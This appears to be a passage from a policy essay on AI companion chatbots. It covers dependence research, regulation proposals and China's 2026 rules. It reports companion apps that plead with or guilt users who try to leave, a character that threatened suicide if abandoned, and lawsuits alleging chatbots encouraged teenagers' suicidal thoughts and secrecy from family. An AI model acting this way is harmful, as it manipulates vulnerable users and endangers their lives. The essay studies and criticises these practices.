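| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | No detectable effect |
| Social health | No detectable effect |

The warm versions lost much of their appeal over the month. Their lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew. The researchers compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they like less and less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. About one more person showed it for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

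This is the best evidence that a companion's design can cause something like dependence, but the measure has a flaw. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of the people the researchers classed as showing signs of dependency may simply have been sorry the study was ending. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put people off, so dependence doesn't rise steadily with warmth.

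### Heavy and isolated users

Small average effects could hide large ones among the people who use companions most. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, daily use averaged 5.3 minutes but ranged from 1 to 28 minutes across participants. Those who spent more time were lonelier at the end, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after adjusting for their starting scores.

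This finding is a correlation, although it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may talk for longer. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the team's preregistered questions, which were about voice and topic, not time. The dependence scale also counts distress at being separated from the chatbot, which attached people may feel without being harmed. Even 28 minutes a day is little compared with Li's five hours.

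Committed users are harder to study over long periods. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. In-person contact statistically accounted for most of that association, because heavier users saw other people less and people who saw others less felt worse. The associations were small, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return. The second survey measured chatbot use and human contact at the same time, so loneliness could have led people to use the chatbot as easily as the reverse.

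Of the 439, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Intensive users were less likely to have stopped, but people who had used it mainly for companionship were no more likely to have stayed than anyone else. If attachment alone made users delay leaving, we would expect companionship users to have stayed more often.

Isolated people may have both the most to gain and the most to lose. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises research finding that companions relieve isolated users' loneliness in the moment, but that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact, especially for people who already lack support. Do and colleagues cite a study in which people with smaller social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and such use was associated with lower well-being. *CoMPASS* (2026) similarly reports a link to loneliness on average and a subgroup whose dependence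 intensifies, but it also mentions Replika users who said that their chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. A rule designed for the average user could therefore give too much or too little protection to the people it affects most.

### Companions that plead with users to stay

Companies already delay users who try to end a conversation, without any help from the law. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user of six popular apps, exchange four rounds of messages and then say goodbye. They read the replies to 200 such goodbyes per app.

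| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and the second most common was to suggest that leaving would hurt the companion. Flourish (bottom row) is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to make money. Its score shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them, but one example isn't enough to show that the company's legal form is the reason.

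The researchers then tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. When the companion begged them not to leave and said it needed them, they stayed for only 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, while guilt and enjoyment did not. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

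A delay of about a minute among strangers is far from dependence. Guilt might work better after two years than after 15 minutes, and a small interview study suggests that it can. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later to take part in the study, the companion told her that it had missed her. Another tried to leave a possessive Character.AI character, which threatened to kill itself if she did. Sixteen volunteers can't show how common such experiences are. But the Replika user's experience suggests that continuity itself could prolong a bond by leaving users a companion to return to.

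### The missing study

No study appears to have tested whether protecting continuity makes people more dependent. The trials vary a companion's voice, topic or warmth, and the surveys compare heavier users with lighter ones. None compares users who have a guarantee of continuity with users who don't.

The closest experiment tests a different protection, a warning before an immersive AI interaction ends. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the warning reduced feelings of loss by about 1.6 standard deviations among people who felt a strong bond, roughly twice the effect among the rest. They found no negative commercial impact. Notice can therefore help the most attached users when an interaction ends, but we can't tell from this result whether a legal right to notice would have made them more attached.

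Researchers could test whether protection deepens dependence with a randomized trial. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. A similar trial could give everyone the same companion but tell a third that it would be available for years, tell another third that they would get a month's notice of any ending, and tell the rest nothing about its future. If the first group spent more time with it and saw their friends less than the others did, the moral-hazard argument would have direct support. Three weeks might be too short to see this, and researchers would have to honour the guarantee.

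Until then, the first and third claims are plausible but untested, and the second is a reasonable guess about how companies behave. The fourth doesn't depend on users' psychology, and the lawsuits over deaths show why it matters most.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, talked on Character.AI to a chatbot playing a character he knew from television. According to testimony on Maryland's *SB827*, a bill on chatbot liability, his mother's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot drew him into a sexual and manipulative relationship. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, it allegedly encouraged them and urged him to "come home" to it, and he died soon afterwards.

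In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to conceal evidence of his plans from his family. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* recounts that when he said he was close only to the chatbot and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him he let people see, while it had seen everything. The case concerns GPT-4o. An FTC commissioner's statement dates the complaint to 26 August, less than three weeks after users began protesting to get that model back.

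These are allegations, and no continuity law prevented either company from changing its companion, so the cases are not evidence that such a law would have led to a death. They illustrate how a company could discover that a companion some users love may be harming others. The Raines allege that the closeness other users valued in GPT-4o drew their son away from his family. Under a law requiring 90 days' notice of any change in personality, a company that found conversations like his would have had to leave the companion unchanged for three months or break the law.

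The company could also have faced liability for waiting. In May 2025, the judge in the Setzer case treated the Character.AI app as a product for the purposes of the suit, according to the website AI Standard of Care. A maker that keeps supplying a product after learning of a dangerous defect usually makes its legal position worse. A continuity duty without an exception for such defects would therefore require companies to keep supplying the product despite the added legal risk.

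A company can act quickly without removing the companion, however. A suicidal teenager who suddenly loses their only confidant may be in more danger that night. The company could first change how the companion responds to talk of suicide and direct the user to people who can help, then decide whether to keep the character.

### Bernstein's recalls

The law professor Gaia Bernstein wants regulators to treat dangerous companions like dangerous drugs or cars. In *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), she proposes that companies prove a companion safe before launch, and that an agency have the power to recall companions already in use. Software is easy to recall. Car makers already fix some defects with remote updates that need no action from the owner. A recalled companion could return after a redesign. The power would matter even if the agency rarely used it, because companies usually recall cars and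 medical devices voluntarily to avoid a compulsory recall.

Bernstein describes proposed bans on companions for minors as recalls of this kind, and thinks a narrower version could cover adults. A continuity duty requires a company to have a good reason for taking a companion away, while a recall requires it to prove the companion is safe before bringing it back. Bernstein knows that adults have been distressed when a companion's personality changed, but takes this as a reason to hurry, because the longer regulators wait, the more people will depend on the dangerous version and the harder they will find the change.

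That argument has some merit, but it supports acting early more than acting without warning, and it is too late to act early for people who have already formed the bond. The comparison with cars is also incomplete. A driver whose brakes have been repaired remotely still has the same car, but a user may not recognise a companion without its human-like manner and flattery, two of the features that Bernstein would let regulators remove.

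The evidence for recalling companions from adults is also weaker than the proposal suggests. Bernstein cites OpenAI's research for the claim that heavy, long-term use *increases* loneliness, but the four-week trial in that research did not assign anyone to heavy use. The brief's own notes mention a study in which 3% of participants reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts, and a recall would take the companion from them too.

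Recalling an AI companion can be compatible with protecting its users. American car makers must notify owners of a safety defect and, without charge, repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the owner. A company recalling a companion could likewise explain why, refund users and help anyone upset by the recall, but users couldn't have a right to keep the recalled version.

### Abrupt loss also harms people

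Defenders of protection can reply that sudden endings also cause harm. In the Reddit communities that Do and colleagues studied, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5% when a typical disruption began, and the odds that it expressed anxiety rose by 10%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, that share would rise to about 2.2%. Loneliness rose more where the platform offered no practical help. The difference in the odds was 49% at first, then narrowed by about 4% a day.

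These figures support helping people through the end of a companion, but they don't show that the companion should have continued. They cover only the two weeks after each event, while any harm from dependence would build up over months or years. Nobody has measured both the short-term effects of an ending and the long-term effects of dependence in the same people.

A critic could add that these users suffered because they were attached, so a law that discouraged attachment would prevent more grief than one that softened the loss. This may be true for people who haven't yet started using a companion. But discouraging attachment does nothing for people who are already attached, and it would be harsh to leave them unprotected in order to deter others.

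### Liability as a deterrent to cultivating attachment

A second reply to the moral-hazard argument is that protection could have the opposite effect, because companies might be less willing to encourage a bond if they had to pay for ending it. At present they collect the revenue from attachment, while users bear most of the harm when the bond ends.

A modest duty would probably not deter a company from encouraging dependence. Suppose preparing for a careful ending costs $2 per user, roughly the estimate for a three-month reserve at Character.AI. Replika's annual plan brings in $5.83 a month per subscriber, so a design that kept each subscriber for an extra two weeks would more than cover the cost. A much larger payment might deter the company but, like large awards for distress, could also discourage it from changing a harmful companion.

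Fear of consequences hasn't stopped companies from using manipulative farewells either. Five of the six apps used them, although a final experiment by De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics that kept people chatting also made them more inclined to abandon the app, criticise it to others and think the company legally liable.

Duties about endings can't address how companies induce dependence, but they don't need to if another rule does. Liability for the design itself is better suited to this. Gordon-Tapiero, in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, argues for applying product liability to companions because companies design them to foster dependency for profit. A company would then be liable for making its companion beg, even if the companion never closed. China's 2026 rules against emotional dependence also address the inducement directly.

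### Protecting an exit without promising permanence

The most persuasive reply is that ending a companion carefully does not make it permanent, and only permanence gives people much reason to deepen their reliance on it. A law requiring 30 days' notice before a companion ends reminds users that it can end. The table applies this reasoning to the main protections, though no study has tested these predictions.

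| Protection | Likely effect on dependence | Effect on an urgent safety change |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reminds users that the companion can end | Delays it, without an exception |
| Refund | Very little | None, though it adds a cost |
| Export | Helps some users move on, and others to keep rebuilding | None |
| Old version for a fixed period | Lets users put off leaving until a known date | Keeps the danger available, without an exception |
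| Permanent access | Gives users the strongest reason to rely on it | Blocks it |

The distinction isn't sharp. A year's notice would feel much like a guarantee to someone who lives day to day. Knowing that the end is near may also make people cling to the companion, as the sadness in the last week of the British trial suggests. A company could exploit that by having the companion plead for a paid extension. Notice should therefore be short enough to remain a warning. The company should deliver it directly rather than through the companion, and should not use it to sell anything.

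### A safety exception

Even a short notice period is too long when a companion is encouraging someone to die. But an exception for anything that a company calls "safety" would swallow the rule, since safety or regulation played a part in half of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues collected. Their category even includes characters that Character.AI removed over copyright claims. A workable exception might read as follows:

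1. The company may change, restrict or withdraw a companion without notice if it has specific evidence of an immediate risk of serious harm to users or others.
2. It may go only as far as the risk requires.
3. It must tell users at the same time what it has changed and whether the change is permanent, and offer crisis help that they can reach without the companion.
4. It must send its evidence to a regulator within 14 days. If the evidence doesn't support the decision, the company owes users whatever it would have owed for giving no notice.
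5. Users keep their refunds and copies of their own material, but nobody can demand the dangerous version back.

Whether a company can skip the notice period depends mainly on the word "immediate". A chatbot that encourages self-harm meets the test on the day the company finds out. Ordinary emotional dependence usually doesn't, because it develops over months and another 30 days will seldom make much difference. A company worried about dependence can still end the companion, but it has to give notice. Character.AI did something similar in 2025, when it announced about a month ahead that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18.

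Luka would probably have failed the test in February 2023. It had good reason to act at once to keep sexual content from children, but Kuyda's wish to set ethical standards did not make the change urgent for adults in Denver. OpenAI would also have failed in August 2025, when it removed GPT-4o as part of a product launch. If it had removed the model because of conversations like those the Raines describe, it would have had a strong case for acting immediately, and users who only wanted their friend back would have had no right to the old version.

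The second condition is the hardest to apply. A companion may be dangerous to a few users and harmless or helpful to most, so the narrowest response would restrict it only for those at risk. But to find them, the company would have to monitor all users' most private conversations, and it would sometimes identify the wrong people.

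## China's 2026 rules against emotional dependence

In 2026 a law meant to reduce emotional dependence on AI companions led to many users in China suddenly losing theirs. On 10 April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. The Measures don't ban AI companions for adults, but Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent withdrew companions from their main chatbot apps around that time, and Li lost Scaramouche.

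### The ban on inducing dependence

The Measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover work assistants, customer service or educational tools unless these involve such interaction.

Article 8 contains the main ban. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the Tokyo law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, translates it as barring providers from catering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction *and* damages their real relationships. On that reading, a user's deep attachment to a companion does not by itself put the provider in breach of the ban. Sixth Tone's summary has "or" instead of "and", which would make the ban much wider. Article 10 also bars providers from making it a goal of the service to induce dependence or replace social contact.

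The rules for children are stricter. Article 14 forbids providers from offering virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and requires a parent's or guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses any other kind of companion. The regulator's draft (国家互联网信息办公室, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, 2025) would have allowed emotional companionship for all minors with a guardian's consent. It would also have banned services that imitate an elderly user's relatives, such as a chatbot based on a widow's late husband, but the final version dropped that ban.

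Article 18 requires providers to remind users, after every two hours of continuous use, to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links this reminder to signs of dependence, but in the Japanese translation it applies to everyone. Providers must also prominently remind users who show such signs that an AI is writing the replies. The two-hour rule would have missed some of Li's use, because she also chatted in short sessions on the way to a café or while walking home from the lab.

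Article 19 requires providers to give users an easy way to leave and to stop the service promptly when they ask. Providers may not continue the conversation to keep them there, which would rule out the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied. This is the easiest of these rules to defend, because it removes a pressure on users without taking away anything they might miss.

### Notice, chat history and fines

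Article 20 requires a provider that stops its service to tell users in advance or, if it can't, to publish a notice promptly. It sets no minimum notice period, so a day's warning might be enough. It doesn't require the provider to give a reason, refund users or help them move to another service, and it doesn't cover persona changes. Article 22 requires a provider to send the regulator a safety assessment if new technology changes its service significantly, but it doesn't require anyone to tell users.

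Article 16 is more useful to someone about to lose a companion. It requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat history, whereas the draft mentioned only deletion. However, it does not specify a file format or provide for direct transfer to another service.

Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can warn a provider, order it to correct the problem and suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000) if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. For Doubao, which has 382 million monthly users, the maximum fine would be less than a hundredth of a cent per user.

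A shutdown order would hurt a large company far more than the fine, but it would not deter a company that has already decided to close its companions. The penalties are therefore weakest against a provider that shuts its companions down without warning.

### The regulators' reasons and a suspicion about births

In explaining the rules, the regulator cited human-like AI's great potential for caring for children and keeping elderly people company, as well as its risks to minors' health, information security and users' lives, according to 程 (2026) in *告别“赛博恋人”？* ("Farewell to 'cyber lovers'?"). Xin Yanyan, an AI governance researcher at Fudan University, also raises a privacy concern in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), arguing that users who think they are receiving comfort are also giving companies emotional data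 for free.

*给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026), a commentary in the provincial newspaper Zhejiang Daily, supports the rules with figures on young people. In a hospital team's survey of more than 40,000 schoolchildren in Wenzhou, about 13% had problems in daily life from overusing AI. In another survey, over a fifth of students said that when something troubled them, they wanted to talk only to AI. Both surveys concern AI in general, not just companions, and neither covers adults, so they support the special rules for minors better than they support the other rules.

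*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that many people suspect the rules also serve the government's policy of raising the birth rate. One user, Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, said that the government bans any app that keeps women too absorbed to have children.

The text of the Measures gives this suspicion little support. They forbid virtual partners to minors, who are not the target of birth policy, and leave them legal for adults. A government using these rules to push women towards marriage would have had more reason to forbid them to adults than to minors. Article 8's concern for users' real relationships is compatible with such a motive, though, and a government needn't announce all its reasons. Two specialists quoted in the same story give a simpler explanation, that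 Chinese regulators had seen reports of young Americans who died by suicide after talking to AI companions.

### What the three companies withdrew

Tencent acted first, removing the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). On 3 July ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would remove user-made characters from their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, on 15 July. 每日经济新闻's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026) reports that a separate Qwen message gave 10 July as the removal date for human-like and user-made characters. Qwen's users therefore had between seven and twelve days' notice that they would lose their characters and chat histories.

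ByteDance gave Doubao's users three months, until 15 October, to view and save their old chats before it was due to delete them. But they could no longer talk to their characters in Doubao after 15 July, so they had only twelve days' notice of losing their companions, three days fewer than OpenAI gave before it retired GPT-4o.

Moving to ByteDance's other app, Maoxiang, didn't preserve the relationship either. Economic Observer's *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026) ("Your AI partner is about to be forced offline") reports that the transfer left out the memory of past conversations and that users had to back up their chats by hand. At ten messages per screenshot, Chen would have needed 3,500 screenshots to save the 35,000 messages she had exchanged with the chatbot of her former boyfriend.

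### What the rules left to the companies

According to Chinese press reports, neither company gave the Measures as a reason in its notice. ByteDance cited an adjustment of product functions. Abroad, Fortune published the Associated Press story as *'I still miss him'* (2026), with a headline in which "Beijing" deleted people's AI boyfriends overnight. The table separates what the government required from what the companies did.

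| | What the Measures require | What Alibaba and ByteDance did |
|---|---|---|
| Companions for adults | Allowed, with limits on how providers run them | Removed user-made characters from Qwen and Doubao |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Banned | Removed them along with everyone else's characters |
| Notice | In advance if possible, with no minimum | 7 to 12 days for Qwen, 12 for Doubao |
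| Chat history | An option to copy and delete it | Qwen ended access at closure, Doubao three months later |
| Moving to another service | Nothing | ByteDance offered Maoxiang |

The best evidence that the companies had a choice is that ByteDance went on offering human-like characters on Maoxiang. 吕 (2026) notes in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* that ByteDance's developer tool, Coze, could also still produce them. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a state institute, said in Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) that the rules set limits on custom characters but did not stop them.

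But the choice was predictable. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 每日经济新闻 that companies withdrew because compliance was expensive and the risks were unclear. It was unclear how much emotion makes an interaction "emotional", so companies that weren't sure preferred to stop. The Measures call for regulating services by type and risk level, but the government had not published the detailed standards when the companies made their announcements.

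Doubao already had more than 8 million custom characters in May 2024. ByteDance could afford to review them all, since spending one minute on each would take a single reviewer about 67 working years, but a character's settings don't show what it will become. Economic Observer points out that users can turn even a character built as a tool into a confidant. Lawyers the newspaper consulted thought a separate app was the safest option, because a general chatbot would otherwise have to apply two sets of rules at once.

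Two other pressures had little to do with emotional dependence. Shanghai's internet regulator announced in late June that a campaign had removed over 14,000 AI characters and agents that broke existing rules, including some for gambling and for generating nude images. Companions also brought in little revenue. Economic Observer reports that at most about 30% of people who came for role-play or emotional support returned the next day, and few wanted to pay. With so little revenue and an uncertain legal risk, a company had reason to leave even without a ban.

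### Users' losses and complaints

Li told Sixth Tone that she could understand the business and regulatory reasons for the shutdown but not its bluntness. Li Linlin, who may be the same woman, told the Associated Press that she had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. She compared the separation to parents forcing a couple apart.

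Other users deleted the apps in protest, loaded their old chats into rival products or urged people to phone the companies and the authorities. Many called the closures a "one-size-fits-all" response and suggested that the companies charge for the service or check users' identities so that adults could stay. These suggestions were practical, since several smaller companion apps began checking identities when users arrived from Doubao and Qwen.

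程 counted 344 complaints about AI characters and agents on a consumer platform by 15 July, but not all of them concerned the closures. One came from someone who said they were a minor and had paid to unlock a companion in another app. They said the app then made a "compliance adjustment" without warning, repeatedly forced changes to the character and limited its affection. If the account is true, the Measures required the app to end any virtual romance with this user, but did not require it to do so without warning or to keep the money. Article 20 wouldn't help, because the service was still running.

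Ruirui, a student about to start her last year of high school, is a harder case. Other pupils had bullied her, and for more than 200 days she talked to a character she had designed, which gave her comfort she couldn't find elsewhere. She is probably under 18 and so in the group the government most wanted to protect. The Measures would have let her keep the character in a special mode for minors if it was a friend but not if it was a boyfriend, whereas the closures took away both kinds.

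Chen's loss looks different because Sixth Tone's reporters call her use an addiction, although they don't quote her calling it one. She still joined a group campaigning for users' rights and said she would gladly pay if Doubao brought the feature back. A user's protest or grief at losing a companion is therefore poor evidence that the companion was good for them.

Chen Yu (not the Chen mentioned earlier), a doctoral student at Fudan who studies AI companionship, wants companies to give users ways to mourn, save memories and move characters. She thinks users can recover only when others acknowledge their distress. Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should also consider how to support people who seek comfort from AI. Ruirui needed that support before she designed her character, and shutting the character down did nothing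 about the bullying.

### Less dependence, or only less warning

It is hard to tell whether the closures reduced dependence. Some users, including Chen, moved to other apps. People who stopped using companions, and perhaps felt better, had little reason to talk to a journalist. To find out, researchers would have to follow a sample of former Doubao users for a year or so and compare them with people who kept similar companions.

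Article 8 might not have covered Chen's case even if ByteDance had kept the feature and obeyed every rule. She built the character herself, so ByteDance could say it had not induced her dependence. She is also neither a child nor elderly, the groups the Measures specially protect. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable people by a single criterion and would add mental state. This would cover more people like Chen, but companies would have to examine users' private conversations even more closely to apply it.

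The Measures did very little to protect users against sudden loss. Article 20 took effect on the day Doubao and Qwen closed their characters, and twelve days' notice would have satisfied it anyway. The right to copy chat history also took effect on the day Qwen's users were due to lose access to theirs.

The government had given companies 96 days to prepare, from 10 April to 15 July. ByteDance and Alibaba announced their decision on day 84. They may have spent most of that time looking for a way to keep the feature, but nothing required them to tell users it was at risk.

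The government could have given users more warning without weakening the rules against dependence. It could have required at least 30 days' notice of a closure and brought that requirement into force in May, ahead of the other rules. ByteDance and Alibaba would then have had to announce the closures by 15 June. Li would have had 30 days with Scaramouche instead of 12, and the ban on inducing dependence would still have begun on 15 July.
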